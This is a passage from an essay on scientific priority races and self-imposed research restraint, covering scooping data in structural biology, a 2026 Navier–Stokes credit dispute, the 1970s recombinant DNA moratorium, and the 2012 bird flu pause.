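In 1957 Robert Merton asked why scientists fought so bitterly over who had discovered something first, even when they were modest in other ways. His answer was that science demands original work and rewards it with recognition. A physicist who publishes a law of nature cannot charge others for using it. The physicist keeps "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in the result, as Merton put it in a line quoted in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025). Scientists therefore have to make a result public to be rewarded for it. Someone who keeps it secret for good gets no recognition, and someone who keeps it secret for a year may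 lose the credit to a rival.

The philosopher Michael Strevens defended this arrangement in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), though it can look unfair that even a close second gets so little. He treats any scheme of scientific rewards as a way of dividing researchers and money among competing lines of research. Society usually gains little from a repeated discovery, so a scheme that fully rewarded the second team would draw people into work that society did not need. This argument assumes that the discovery does good. When it is dangerous, a rule that helps researchers make it efficiently also brings the danger sooner.

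More than 60 percent of the American scientists Warren Hagstrom surveyed for *Competition in Science* (1974) had at least once seen someone else publish their discovery first. About a third worried about this happening to their current work. Scientists who published a lot and were often cited were especially likely to have lost a race, and young scientists were especially likely to worry. Anyone proposing an agreement to withhold results therefore has to persuade prominent scientists who know from experience that delay can mean losing a race. In *For money or glory?*, Hong and Walsh (2009) compared Hagstrom's data with a newer survey to see whether competition and secrecy had grown over 30 years. Hill and Stein cite this study as evidence that such losses remain common in experimental biology.

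The race to be first works against withholding partly because several people often make the same discovery independently. Merton (1963) observed that scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had been pointing this out for a century and a half.

### What the second team loses

Hill and Stein measured the penalty for coming second in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive records the upload date but hides the structure until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams had uploaded the same structure before any rival's became public. They counted the team whose structure came out first as the winner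 and the others as "scooped".

The teams' experience and prestige were weak predictors of who would win, so the difference between winners and losers is a reasonable estimate of the effect of coming second. Scooped papers were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals and received 21 percent fewer citations. But the loser still got about 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations, far more than it would in a winner-takes-all race. Prize committees may give the second team less credit than other researchers do.

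After being scooped, scientists received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, with a larger loss for novices (34 percent) than for veterans (16 percent). This supports Szilard's view that young physicists give up more by withholding. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65 percent of their combined citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent, less than its rival.

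Scientists expect much worse. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists about a hypothetical paper and compared the answers with the archive's records:

| | What the biologists expected | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first after submission | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing if scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations if scooped | 59% | 21% |

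Multiplying the first and last rows gives an expected loss of about 16 percent of citations based on the biologists' estimates, compared with 0.6 percent based on the records. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025). Better information might therefore make a short delay easier to accept.

It would help less with a long delay. The losing teams in these races had already finished their work and uploaded it. Hill and Stein found that top journals rarely, if ever, accepted a paper submitted after a rival's had appeared. A team that withholds its manuscript for two years runs that risk.

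### Important results attract the most rivals

In a second study, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein examined how competition affects the quality of research. In their model, a scientist can improve a project by spending longer on it, but each extra week gives a rival more time to publish. Because the most promising projects attract the most competitors, the model predicts that scientists will rush them most.

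To test this, they predicted how many citations a protein's structure would receive, using what researchers could have known about the protein beforehand, such as how many papers others had written about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The structures with higher predicted citations were 60 percent more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on technical measures of quality, which assess how well a structure fits the experimental data.

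The difficulty of working with important proteins does not fully explain why their structures were of lower quality. Hill and Stein compared researchers who competed to publish with federally funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of structures and who cared less about journals. Only about 20 percent of the federally funded groups' structures appeared in a journal article, compared with more than 80 percent of other researchers' structures. Difficulty alone would have made quality fall equally steeply with importance in both groups, but it fell more steeply among the researchers who competed to publish. In a separate survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers also said they would work faster and do fewer checks when they believed a project was very competitive.

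Because important results attract rivals, a dangerous result that opens up a new field will be harder to withhold than an equally dangerous one that few people find interesting. Scientists who skip technical checks to save time may also spend less time thinking about misuse, though Hill and Stein did not study that.

### The secrets scientists already keep

Scientists readily keep secrets when it helps them compete. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80 percent of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulated findings before journal publication.

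Many scientists also refuse to share after publishing. Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues surveyed 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the 100 American universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. According to Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002), 47 percent of the geneticists who had asked other academics for data, materials or information about published findings had been refused at least once in three years. In the same survey, 44 percent of geneticists and 32 percent of other life scientists admitted to withholding data. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* reports that those who withheld data were more likely to have ties to industry beyond research funding. In a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows, *Data withholding and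 the next generation of scientists*, 23 percent had asked for something and been refused.

In *Codifying Collegiality*, Pham-Kanter, Zinner and Campbell (2014) repeated much of the survey in 2013, after funders and journals had introduced rules on sharing. Of 1,165 respondents, 65 percent said that the National Institutes of Health's policies had encouraged sharing, while 58 percent credited their advisers' example and 51 percent the norms of their field. Around 90 percent said they always submitted data when a journal required it, although those who broke the rules faced few formal or informal sanctions. The respondents were describing their own behavior and may have flattered themselves. Still, the results suggest that many researchers follow a rule without much fear of punishment, at least when they give up little by doing so.

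Competitive secrecy and restraint can look the same from outside, since in both cases a laboratory has a result and says nothing. But a scientist who keeps quiet to be first will publish once the paper is ready, while restraint requires continued silence. The surveys therefore show that scientists can keep secrets, but not that they will do so when it means giving up credit.

### How many rivals a secret can survive

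A simple calculation shows how quickly silence becomes riskier as the number of rivals grows. Suppose each rival, working alone, would take five years on average to reach the withheld result, a rate of 0.2 per year. Suppose also that the rate is constant, so a rival who has worked for three years without success is no closer than one who has just begun. Economists have often modeled patent races this way, as Hill and Stein note.

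The chance that one rival has still not found the result after a year is exp(−0.2), or about 82 percent. If m rivals work independently, the chance that none of them has found it is that figure multiplied by itself m times, or exp(−0.2m). The chance of losing priority in a year of silence is therefore

1 − exp(−0.2m).

| Rivals | Chance of losing priority within a year | Time until the chance reaches one half |
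|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 3 years 6 months |
| 2 | 33% | 1 year 9 months |
| 5 | 63% | 8 months |
| 10 | 86% | 4 months |
| 20 | 98% | 2 months |

A researcher with two rivals might accept a year's silence. With twenty, silence means almost certainly giving the discovery away.

An agreement helps by taking rivals out of the race, so the risk depends on how many capable people do not join. If 18 of 20 rivals agree to keep quiet, the remaining two leave a risk of 33 percent. If 180 of 200 agree, the rate of agreement is still 90 percent, but the remaining 20 leave a risk of 98 percent. A large field therefore needs a much higher rate of agreement than a small one to protect its members equally well, and it is less likely to have the ties that help produce agreement.

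The model also gives a rough measure of how much scientists can overestimate their competition, as Fermi and the French team did in 1939. Raising the chance of being scooped from 3 percent to 27 percent takes about ten times as many competitors, so Hill and Stein's biologists answered, in effect, as if they had ten times as many rivals as they really did.

In practice, the rate at which laboratories reach a result is not constant. News of fission made the search for neutrons an obvious next step for any well-equipped laboratory. When a result becomes that easy to reach, even one rival outside the agreement may be enough to make withholding fail.

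### Proving a date without publishing

Scientists have long looked for ways to establish priority while keeping a result secret. The French Academy of Sciences accepts sealed, dated envelopes, and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier used one in 1772 for findings on combustion. In October 1939, six months after rejecting Szilard's plan, Joliot, Halban and Kowarski deposited an envelope about chain reactions in uranium, which stayed closed until after the war.

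A sealed envelope can protect a discoverer's place in history without advancing their career or influence. The mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a soldier in the French army, sent the French Academy of Sciences a sealed paper on random processes in February 1940 and died that June. The Academy did not open it until 2000, so nobody could build on it for sixty years. Doeblin then received credit for ideas that others, notably Kiyosi Itô, had since developed independently.

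Journals offer a less formal version by printing the date they received a manuscript, but that date may do little to protect a team that publishes second. In the structural biology races, every losing team had an official record that it had finished before it could have seen the winner's published structure, and such teams still lost citations. The date could show that they had not copied, but editors and readers favored the paper that came out first.

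A cryptographic timestamp lets a researcher date a finding before disclosing it, without relying on an academy or a journal. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a string of scrambled letters, which he explained two years later. The modern equivalent uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short code. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly work backward from the code to the text. A researcher posts the code first and the file later, and anyone can check that they match. A match proves that the file existed when the code was posted, but not who wrote it or whether it is right. Someone could post codes for ten contradictory conjectures and later reveal only the one that turned out to be true.

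Another remedy is to promise credit later, as Breit did with his assurance that withheld papers would appear with their original dates. Some journals now have a grace period in which they will still consider a scooped paper. That helps someone who waits a few months, but a dangerous result may need to stay secret for years.

Funding and follow-up work are harder to protect than the date. Grant reviewers want to see results, and the people best qualified to judge those results are often the discoverer's rivals. A discoverer who keeps working in secret will soon have more results to withhold, but stopping means giving up the lead. The National Institutes of Health protected follow-up work for some studies that search whole genomes for links to disease. Researchers had to release their data at once, but for 12 months only they and their collaborators could publish work based on the data. According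 to Pham-Kanter and colleagues, 77 percent of those who deposited data submitted their first paper within that time. This arrangement requires making the data public, so it doesn't help when the data themselves are dangerous.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A dispute in September 2026 showed how a rumor alone can start a race. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, a question with a $1 million prize. On 15 August, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, obtained a proof that this can happen in the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They delayed announcing it because, by Buckmaster's account, they wanted time to turn a computer-generated proof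 into something people could read.

On 1 September, researchers at OpenAI heard rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set that includes Navier–Stokes. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they then set a new internal model to work on all the open problems. About 88 hours after that work began, a group of roughly 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can also break down under a smooth force. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI announced this 12 hours after Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their own results.

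Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had learned of their approach, though he said he did not know whether it had used their data. He told Live Science, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that almost nobody else was using a smooth force, and the pair had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

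Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that it had given different groups of agents every version of the problem, with and without a force. It acknowledged the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem. It also said it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

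The published accounts do not settle whether the pair's drafts helped OpenAI. Both sides agree that a rumor about them came first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too." Even without revealing a method, the rumor could prompt a rival to try by suggesting that a solution was within reach, and a rival with enough computing power found one in four days. A timestamp could have proved what Buckmaster and Alpöge had done by August, but it could not have stopped someone else from reaching the more famous next step first.

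They had also benefited from other people's openness. The European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested, and Buckmaster credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind his own work. Live Science reported a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that researchers may now have reason to stop sharing promising directions. If they stopped, individual secrets would be easier to keep, but there would be less of the early exchange of results that holds an invisible college together, and its members would have less chance to agree on what should stay secret.

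## How molecular biologists paused recombinant DNA research in the 1970s

The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 avoided part of the priority problem, because nobody had to hide a finished result. Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources, such as a frog and a bacterium. They often attach the piece they want to study to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. One bacterium can then grow into a colony with millions of copies of that piece.

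### From a phone call to a vote, 1971 to 1973

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the combined DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, where the phage group had once run its own summer course. Robert Pollack, who taught the course Mertz attended, feared that the bacteria might spread a tumor virus's genes among people, and later compared the situation to the time before Hiroshima. On 28 June he telephoned Berg and urged him to drop the experiment.

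Berg and Pollack were already in touch. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, quotes the letter in which Berg recommended Mertz for the course that March. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted others. By his account in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily sat up until midnight drinking beer and discussing the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. He also asked virologists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that Francis Crick, who had worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson, had no comment. By that winter Berg had decided not to put the combined DNA into bacteria.

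Mertz had doubts of her own and gave up the project. In June 1972 she made the SV40 combination much more easily with EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA at a particular sequence. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had put it into bacteria, she said she had sterilized it instead. Yi thinks she had a very real chance of being the first person to clone a gene.

Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) cloned genes first. Cohen (2013), who has an interest in the question of who invented gene cloning, points out in *DNA cloning* that Mertz's experiment might have failed anyway, because later research showed that inserting DNA at the site Berg's group used disrupts a gene the plasmid needs. But Mertz did not know about this flaw, so as far as she could tell, she was giving up a major discovery.

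By March 1973, Cohen and Boyer had shown that bacteria would copy plasmids joined in this way. Cohen wanted to keep the news quiet until they published, but Boyer reported it in June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal meeting in New Hampshire. One listener remarked that researchers could now put together any DNA they wanted. That afternoon, two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to schedule a discussion of the hazards. The discussion took about half an hour the next morning. The participants who had not yet left voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine to set up a committee, and agreed to publish the request.

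Singer and Söll drafted the letter, and *Science* printed it in September. They warned that some hybrid molecules might be hazardous to laboratory workers and the public. The biochemist Hans Kornberg read it in Britain and brought it to two committees. He then wrote to Berg for help, in a letter that begins "My dear Paul" (Kornberg (1974)). Publication spread the warning to people who had not been in New Hampshire, and Kornberg's friendship with Berg made it easier for him to follow up.

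### Eleven signers

When the Academy asked Singer who should lead its study, she suggested her friend Berg. Berg chose six others and met them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. They were David Baltimore of MIT, Daniel Nathans of Johns Hopkins, Sherman Weissman of Yale, Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University, Richard Roblin of Harvard Medical School and Watson, who now directed Cold Spring Harbor. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991), a former director of the NIH, reports Berg's recollection that Zinder said the group ought to have the courage to ask others to hold off on such work.

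Most of the group were experts on tumor viruses. When their discussions widened to antibiotic resistance, which plasmids often carry, they brought in Cohen, Boyer, and David Hogness and Ronald Davis of Berg's department. Berg connected these newcomers, who were best able to do the experiments, with the virus researchers, who worried most about them. Cohen worked down the hall from Berg, and Boyer had supplied EcoRI to Berg's student John Morrow. Among the virus researchers, Watson, Baltimore, Zinder and Roblin had all taken part in a conference on tumor virus hazards that Berg organized in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast.

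The eleven published their letter in July 1974 in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment:

1. Giving bacteria resistance to an antibiotic, or the ability to make a toxin, that those bacteria did not already have.
2. Joining DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

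They asked only that scientists carefully weigh any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The Academy endorsed the recommendations, which Fredrickson thinks made it harder to accuse a handful of Americans of acting on impulse.

The moratorium still allowed a great deal of exciting work. By late 1974, Hogness's group had used Cohen's plasmid to clone fruit fly DNA, and Davis's group had shown that a bacterial virus could also carry foreign DNA. Both men had signed the letter, and their groups' experiments complied with it.

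### Asilomar, February 1975

Berg also led the organizers of the international meeting, held at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. He took suggestions for the guest list but made the final choice himself. About 90 American scientists and about 60 from other countries attended. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended.

The organizers kept the subject narrow. They considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT who had taught Mertz, but decided against it after he proposed to discuss eugenics and who should control research. Yi's account of this episode draws partly on the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky's history. Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. Cobb notes that Matthew Meselson, who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained that threat,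 was absent, as was the immunologist Niels Jerne, whom the organizers had asked to join them. The narrow agenda made agreement easier, but it also led to later complaints that a scientific elite had decided for everyone.

Baltimore told the participants that if they could not reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to. They still struggled to agree. Stanley Falkow, a member of the working group on plasmids, complained that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause to end without new rules. Lederberg feared that any written recommendations would become law.

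The organizers let the objectors argue their case but gave them no veto. They drafted a statement overnight and put it to a show of hands on the last morning. A large majority approved it, and Watson, Lederberg and Cohen were among the few who voted against it. According to the published summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the participants were particularly concerned with whether the pause should end. They concluded that most work could resume, with stricter precautions for more hazardous experiments, but that a few experiments were still too dangerous to do.

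This outcome counts somewhat against the idea that one eminent dissenter can wreck an agreement. Three well-known scientists opposed the statement, and nobody has reported that any of them ignored it, though Cohen certainly had the means to. But they were voting on how to restart the research, and the result gave them much of what they wanted.

In November 1974, four months into the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods, though this was not widely known. Berg knew, and feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Robert Helling, a coauthor whom Stanford had not named as an inventor, asked Cohen about the patent at Asilomar, and Cohen refused to discuss it. A patent application could establish a claim to the technique during the pause, which a withheld paper on neutrons could not have done for Szilard's young physicists. The application also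 gave other biologists reason to question the motives of those asking them to go slow.

### From recommendations to rules

The NIH set up its advisory committee in October 1974. Right after Asilomar, the committee adopted the meeting's recommendations as interim rules for NIH-funded research. Hogness led the first attempt at permanent guidelines. Many scientists wrote in to criticize the next draft, most because they found it too lax, and a second group revised it. In December 1975 the committee compared three versions and voted item by item.

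The NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set out which kinds of laboratory and which plasmids scientists could use for each kind of experiment, and nobody could use a new plasmid until the NIH certified it. The guidelines applied only to institutions that took NIH money. The historian Susan Wright, whom Yi cites, found that some critics objected to this limit because companies could legally ignore the guidelines.

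### Did the moratorium hold?

In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan writes that no violations of the voluntary phase are known. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* goes further and describes the moratorium as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. That claim is too strong, since nobody inspected laboratories.

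Better evidence comes from people outside Berg's circle. Johnson, who directed research at the drug company Eli Lilly, later wrote that work had stopped, including at Lilly, until after Asilomar. Lilly did not depend on federal grants, and its scientists were not among the signers.

Restraint had begun before the letter, when Cohen set conditions on sharing his plasmid, pSC101. For almost a year it was the only plasmid known to be suitable for cloning foreign DNA. According to his August 1974 memo, *Self-Regulation re: Molecular Cloning Experiments*, Cohen sent the plasmid only to scientists who agreed not to use it to put DNA from tumor viruses or human disease viruses into bacteria, not to create new combinations of antibiotic resistance, and not to pass it on outside their own laboratories.

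Time's *Doomsday* reports that as other biologists hurried to isolate more plasmids and enzymes, Berg, Cohen and others became more convinced that the field needed some controls. In his memo, Cohen mentioned a very few scientists who might have been prepared to do dangerous experiments. But as far as he knew, every recipient of the plasmid had kept the agreement, even though he could not enforce it after sending the plasmid out.

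Cohen had an interest in making self-regulation look effective. He feared that outsiders would impose strict rules, and he wanted the memo's reader to tell people in Britain that scientists could regulate themselves. But his admission that he had little power is plausible, because he could choose whom to trust with a plasmid but do little afterward. A laboratory that has a plasmid can grow as much as it likes, whereas an enzyme runs out and its supplier can refuse the next batch. Cohen also noted that scientists had kept their promises before the letter brought what he called "very substantial peer group pressures".

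An unknown scientist could not always insist on such promises. In August 1971 Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, gave a talk at Cold Spring Harbor about hybrid viruses that he hesitated to share. He wanted recipients to acknowledge the hazards and take precautions. Watson, whom he had never met, came up to him and listed ways to force him to hand over samples. Lewis sent the viruses the next month, then pressed his superiors to require a written agreement from anyone who received such material. The NIH eventually took precautions of this kind.

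### The insulin experiment at UCSF

The best-known breach came after the pause, when the NIH guidelines were in force. In early 1977 several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin. Boyer's laboratory had built a more convenient plasmid, pBR322, and the NIH committee provisionally approved it in mid-January. Boyer called a colleague in San Francisco from Miami with the news, and the colleague called Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich did not know that the NIH director still had to certify the plasmid, and he began using it to clone the rat insulin gene.

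On 4 February Ullrich and others learned at a laboratory meeting that the NIH had not certified the plasmid. They made no new clones but kept growing and examining the ones they had. On 1 March an NIH official told Ullrich's laboratory director, Howard Goodman, that the plasmid was not certified. The next day Ullrich confirmed that he had the insulin gene.

William Rutter, who headed the department, then telephoned DeWitt Stetten, a deputy director of the NIH. Rutter testified years later that he spoke "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". Rutter said he and Stetten agreed that the group should destroy the clones, and Ullrich said he did so on 19 March. Ullrich repeated the work with another plasmid, pMB9, which the NIH certified on 18 April. The group submitted its paper three weeks later and announced the result at a press conference in May without mentioning the first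 experiment.

Word of the breach spread slowly. In May a technician's gossip reached the chairman of the university's biosafety committee, but the committee never got a full account. The director of the NIH office for recombinant DNA apparently first heard of the breach on 9 September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter at *Science*, called the office. Stetten had known for almost six months. Wade's article appeared on 30 September. The next month, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the group had finished so fast when a Harvard team doing similar work under the same rules was taking considerably longer.

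The university and the NIH investigated but took no further action, and the Senate held hearings. In 1995, in a patent case between the University of California and Eli Lilly, a federal judge found that the researchers had knowingly kept using the clones, that the published data came from pBR322 and not from pMB9 as the paper stated, and that Rutter had not been candid with the Senate. Goodman had been negotiating with Lilly and Genentech, Boyer's new company, within days of learning of the violation. His notes of one call to Genentech include the words "Lay low. Not approved." The judge held the patent unenforceable, but an appeals court reversed that part of the ruling in 1997, reasoning that the choice of plasmid did not affect whether the invention deserved a patent.

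The plasmid proved safer than the alternatives, and the NIH certified it in July 1977. The case is still a discouraging test of informal enforcement. Many people at UCSF and a senior official knew what had happened and kept it private for months. Rutter and Goodman were worried enough to exchange registered letters about what they had done, but the threat of exposure did not make them report it. The small group had its own norm, which was to work fast. Yi quotes an observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory in this period and found that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

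The case also weakens the evidence that scientists observed the earlier moratorium. That pause lasted seven months, and the UCSF breach took about eight months to reach print, even though the university had a biosafety committee and written rules. A similar breach in late 1974 could easily have stayed secret until the pause ended, when fewer people would have had a reason to look for it.

### How much to credit the network

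All the known breaches came after formal rules had replaced voluntary restraint.

| Period | What held researchers back | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1971 to mid-1973 | Berg's and Mertz's own decisions | None |
| Late 1973 to July 1974 | Promises to Cohen in return for the plasmid | None |
| July 1974 to February 1975 | The request in the Berg letter | None |
| February 1975 to June 1976 | Asilomar recommendations, adopted by the NIH | None |
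| After June 1976 | NIH guidelines, with grants at stake | UCSF in 1977, Martin Cline in 1980 |

Rules did not necessarily work worse than trust. By 1977 more laboratories could clone genes, companies were offering money for the results, and the guidelines were so detailed that scientists could break them by accident. The guidelines also made breaches easier to recognize.

The NIH enforced the rules through its grants. When it could not find a safety agreement for Charles Thomas of Harvard, who had said the dangers were imaginary, it held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months. Investigators concluded that he had followed the guidelines. Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad after promising not to. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants, and for three years certain new applications had to include the report of the investigation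 into his conduct. He was penalized partly for breaking the DNA guidelines, but his treatment of the patients was the more serious offense.

Wartime pressure and editorial control are easy to dismiss as rival explanations for the 1974 pause. No war was pressuring these biologists to keep silent, and journal editors had little to do with the pause because the scientists stopped before there were papers to reject.

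Fear of losing funding is harder to rule out as a motive. The NIH had no rule in force during the voluntary pause, so fear of breaking one cannot explain it. But university scientists knew that the signers had asked the agency for guidelines, and a researcher who ignored the pause might soon have had to explain this to the people judging a grant application. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists complied at first because they feared the hazard, and soon also because a breach could reduce public support for the whole field. Lilly's halt fits either of these motives better than fear of losing a grant.

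Scarce materials probably mattered most before July 1974, while Cohen held the only suitable plasmid. His control was already weakening as many researchers requested it, and by November Davis's group had a bacterial virus that could serve a similar purpose. If scarcity alone had prevented the forbidden experiments, someone should have tried them as supplies improved. Nobody is known to have done so, but the pause ended only three months after November.

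The pause was also easier to comply with because it was short and narrow. In the simple model of a race, where a rival needs five years on average to reach a result, one laboratory that ignored the moratorium would have had an 11 percent chance of reaching it within seven months and a 45 percent chance within three years. With an end date in sight and most cloning still allowed, a scientist could wait for Asilomar without risking much. This may explain more of the good compliance than friendship does. When later restrictions lasted longer, Boyer's company, Genentech, worked around them. It decided to make human insulin from an artificial gene, partly because the NIH guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA in the same way.

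Personal trust mattered most in getting the pause started. Pollack could telephone Berg, Singer could recommend Berg to the Academy, and Berg could gather the few people whose agreement counted. Unlike Szilard in 1939, Berg had given up his own experiment almost three years before he asked anyone else to wait, so nobody could suspect him of trying to slow down rivals while he went ahead.

Trust explains much less about who complied. There is no sign that strangers broke the moratorium more often than Berg's friends, as we would expect if close ties had been the main reason people complied. The company scientists at Lilly also stopped. But the insulin breach happened close to the center of the network. Boyer had signed the 1974 letter, his laboratory had made the plasmid, and the mistaken go-ahead had started with his telephone call.

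## Later pauses in biology over bird flu, embryo editing and mirror bacteria

Biology grew so much after the 1970s that eleven signers could no longer speak for the field. Small groups of biologists have still tried since 2012 to prevent three kinds of work: making bird flu more contagious, starting pregnancies with gene-edited embryos, and building bacteria from mirror-image molecules. The bird flu pause lasted a year, the attempt to prevent pregnancies with edited embryos failed, and nobody can make mirror bacteria yet.

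### The bird flu pause of 2012

In late 2011 *Science* and *Nature* were considering papers by two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. Each team had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. On 20 December, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012), the US government asked both journals to print only the main conclusions and leave out details that others could copy.

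A month later, in Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues' *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (2012), 39 researchers announced a 60-day pause. They agreed to do nothing to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and to stop experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* that they continued to defend the research as safe and important.

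An agreement among 39 people could cover this work because few laboratories were able to do it. The work required high-security facilities, trained staff and usually a government's permission. Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the two disputed studies, both signed, along with the heads of several other leading flu laboratories. Many signers already knew one another well. Fouchier worked with Albert Osterhaus in Rotterdam, for example, and Robert Webster with Richard Webby in Memphis.

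The leaders of the pause also gave up less than the physicists of 1939 would have by staying silent, because the pause stopped new experiments but not the publication of the two papers. In March 2012 the government's biosecurity board reversed its advice and recommended publishing revised versions in full, unanimously in one case and by 12 votes to 6 in the other. Both papers appeared by the end of June. Fouchier and Kawaoka thus secured credit for being first, while the pause kept rivals from catching up.

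No one is known to have broken the voluntary pause, but friendship may have had little to do with it. The government had intervened before anyone signed, and flu researchers had reason to fear stricter rules or the loss of grants if they carried on.

The signers extended the pause so that governments could review safety. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that researchers with their governments' approval should resume. A Dutch commission had found the precautions in Fouchier's laboratory appropriate, while Canada had decided that such viruses needed the highest level of containment. In January 2013 the original 39 signers and one new one declared the pause over. They wrote in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues) that the pause's aims had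 been met in some countries and nearly met in others. Kawaoka still had to wait for the US government, as he told Scientific American in *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*.

The people who wanted to do the experiments had therefore decided when the voluntary pause began and ended. In February 2013 the US health department took over part of that decision. It would fund such work on H5N1 only if a proposal met seven conditions, including that the virus could also arise in nature and that no safer method could answer the question. Officials above the funding agency had to review each proposal.

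After accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, scientists split openly over research that created potential pandemic viruses. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail it until someone had properly assessed the risks. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do the work safely. In October the government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS.

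That funding pause lasted until 2017. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, told Zadeh in *The Doomsday Organism* that many papers came out as soon as it ended, as if work had continued in the background. This is weak evidence of a breach, since the pause allowed exceptions for urgent work and did not cover private or foreign funding. A broader US policy of May 2024 also applied only to government-funded research. A year later President Trump ordered its replacement and suspended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in the meantime.

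### He Jiankui and the people who knew

CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place, spread through biology after Jennifer Doudna's laboratory at Berkeley described it in 2012. It made editing human embryos practical for many more laboratories. Such edits are controversial because a child born from an edited embryo can pass the change to descendants.

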